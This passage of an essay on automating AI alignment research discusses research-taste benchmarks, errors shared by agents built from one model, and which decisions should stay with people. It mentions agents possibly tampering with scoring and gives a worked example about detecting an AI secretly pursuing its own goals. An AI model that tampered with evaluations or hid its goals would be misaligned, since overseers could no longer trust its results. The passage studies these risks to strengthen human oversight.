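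Carlsmith also finds some comfort in other fields having similar difficulties. Developers who want AI to do biology or engineering need ways to judge work that has no simple score, so they have commercial reasons to solve the problem. But he recognises that the solutions may arrive too late, and that alignment may be harder to evaluate than other fields.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes the pessimistic case more strongly. Progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, and developers can try again after a mistake. But people have to judge alignment themselves and may be wrong, and a bad enough failure may be permanent. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

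The comment and Carlsmith's essay are largely compatible. If experimental alignment research is easy to automate but choosing the experiments is not, laboratories could automate most of the work and still have agendas that no one can check. That would be better than having less research, but alignment research would not keep pace with capabilities research in the choice of experiments, which matters most for finding overlooked dangers.

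### Easy measurements and shared errors

Agents could distort a research agenda without intending to. The most obvious risk is that laboratories will assign them problems where progress can be measured well, because agents succeed on those, and will then see more progress on such problems and assign more of them. This could happen even if the agents had good taste in problems, and a person with good taste would face the same pressure if every progress report included measurements.

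Bowkis and colleagues expect the risk to grow when agents start inventing the measurements. A flaw in a popular measure affects all the research that tries to improve results on it, not just one paper. Training on human approval adds to the problem because it removes only the errors people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them.

They worry particularly about errors shared by many pieces of research. Agents built from the same model share training data and tendencies, so a hundred of them may provide closer to one independent opinion than a hundred. In a mild example of this, the nine agents converged on similar ideas when they had no separate starting points.

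A calculation shows how much this can matter. Imagine ten papers on whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals, starting from even odds. Each paper halves the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. Treating that 10% as unaffected by the results, the probability is

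*0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%*

The risk is 5.1%, about 50 times greater than it seemed. An eleventh paper of the same kind would lower it only to 5.0%. Research that reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 2% would lower it to 1.1%.

The most important question therefore depends on what the existing research has in common, which a judge can't see by comparing two proposals at a time. Neither TASTE nor the other benchmarks of research taste test for this. An agent that has read the whole literature could in principle be very good at finding shared assumptions, perhaps better than a person who has read a tenth of it. But it is unlikely to suggest testing an assumption that it holds itself.

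People share assumptions too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. The ten researchers in TASTE came from just two organisations. Having people set the research agenda is a safeguard only to the extent that their assumptions differ from the agents' and from one another's.

### Which work to hand over

The evidence supports giving agents tasks whose results people can check with reasonable effort. Agents can run experiments that people have specified. They can also search for methods that improve a chosen measure, if they can't tamper with the scoring and somebody tests the best methods on new data. They can look for earlier work if they have access to forums and company blogs as well as papers. It is also reasonable to let agents choose which experiments to run when each costs a few dollars, because a poor one wastes almost nothing.

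Agents can also write proposals for people to choose from. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in the selection for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. The 37th-place result suggests that models can produce usable ideas, but people choosing from a long list also make mistakes, as the last-place proposal shows.

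Choosing between large projects is a better use of human time. A project in the Fellows Program occupies two people for four months and can use $60,000 of computing. TASTE estimates that researchers pick the better of two clearly different proposals 17 percentage points more often than Fable does. If picking the better project gains the equivalent of 100 hours of work, the researchers' higher accuracy gains an average of 17 hours per choice. Reading and discussing both proposals takes two researchers about 40 minutes combined.

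That calculation doesn't hold when the proposals are close or the researchers are unsure. Judging by the 53% figure, one person's preference between two ordinary proposals is nearly worthless. A laboratory could instead run a small pilot of each, or fund both if they rely on different assumptions. Arguing about which is better is worthwhile mainly if it leaves someone confident.

A model should not have a veto over proposals either. The filters in SoundnessBench let through most unsound proposals or, when told to be strict, rejected most sound ones. If a person sees only the proposals that pass such a filter, the filter already determines much of the research agenda.

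People have the strongest reason to keep making the decisions that affect many projects at once, such as what to measure, which dangers the research as a whole should cover, and which shared assumptions to test. These decisions are few enough for people to spend days on each, and a mistake in any of them would set back many projects. Agents can help by listing the assumptions behind a set of papers or arguing that a neglected danger deserves attention. People can check this work without accepting the agent's ranking of which problems matter most.

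Laboratories also need to know how much of their research already depends on agents, and staff surveys may be a poor way to find out. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research and concluded that the report's survey of how staff use models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and wording, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

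Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct way to measure agents' abilities. Testers would take the notes, code and meeting records of a research project that finished after a model's training data ended, and compare how well agents and people continue the work from some point in the middle. This could include asking both which question to pursue next. But the records would show only how the team's own choice turned out, so testers would also have to carry out some of the options the team rejected.
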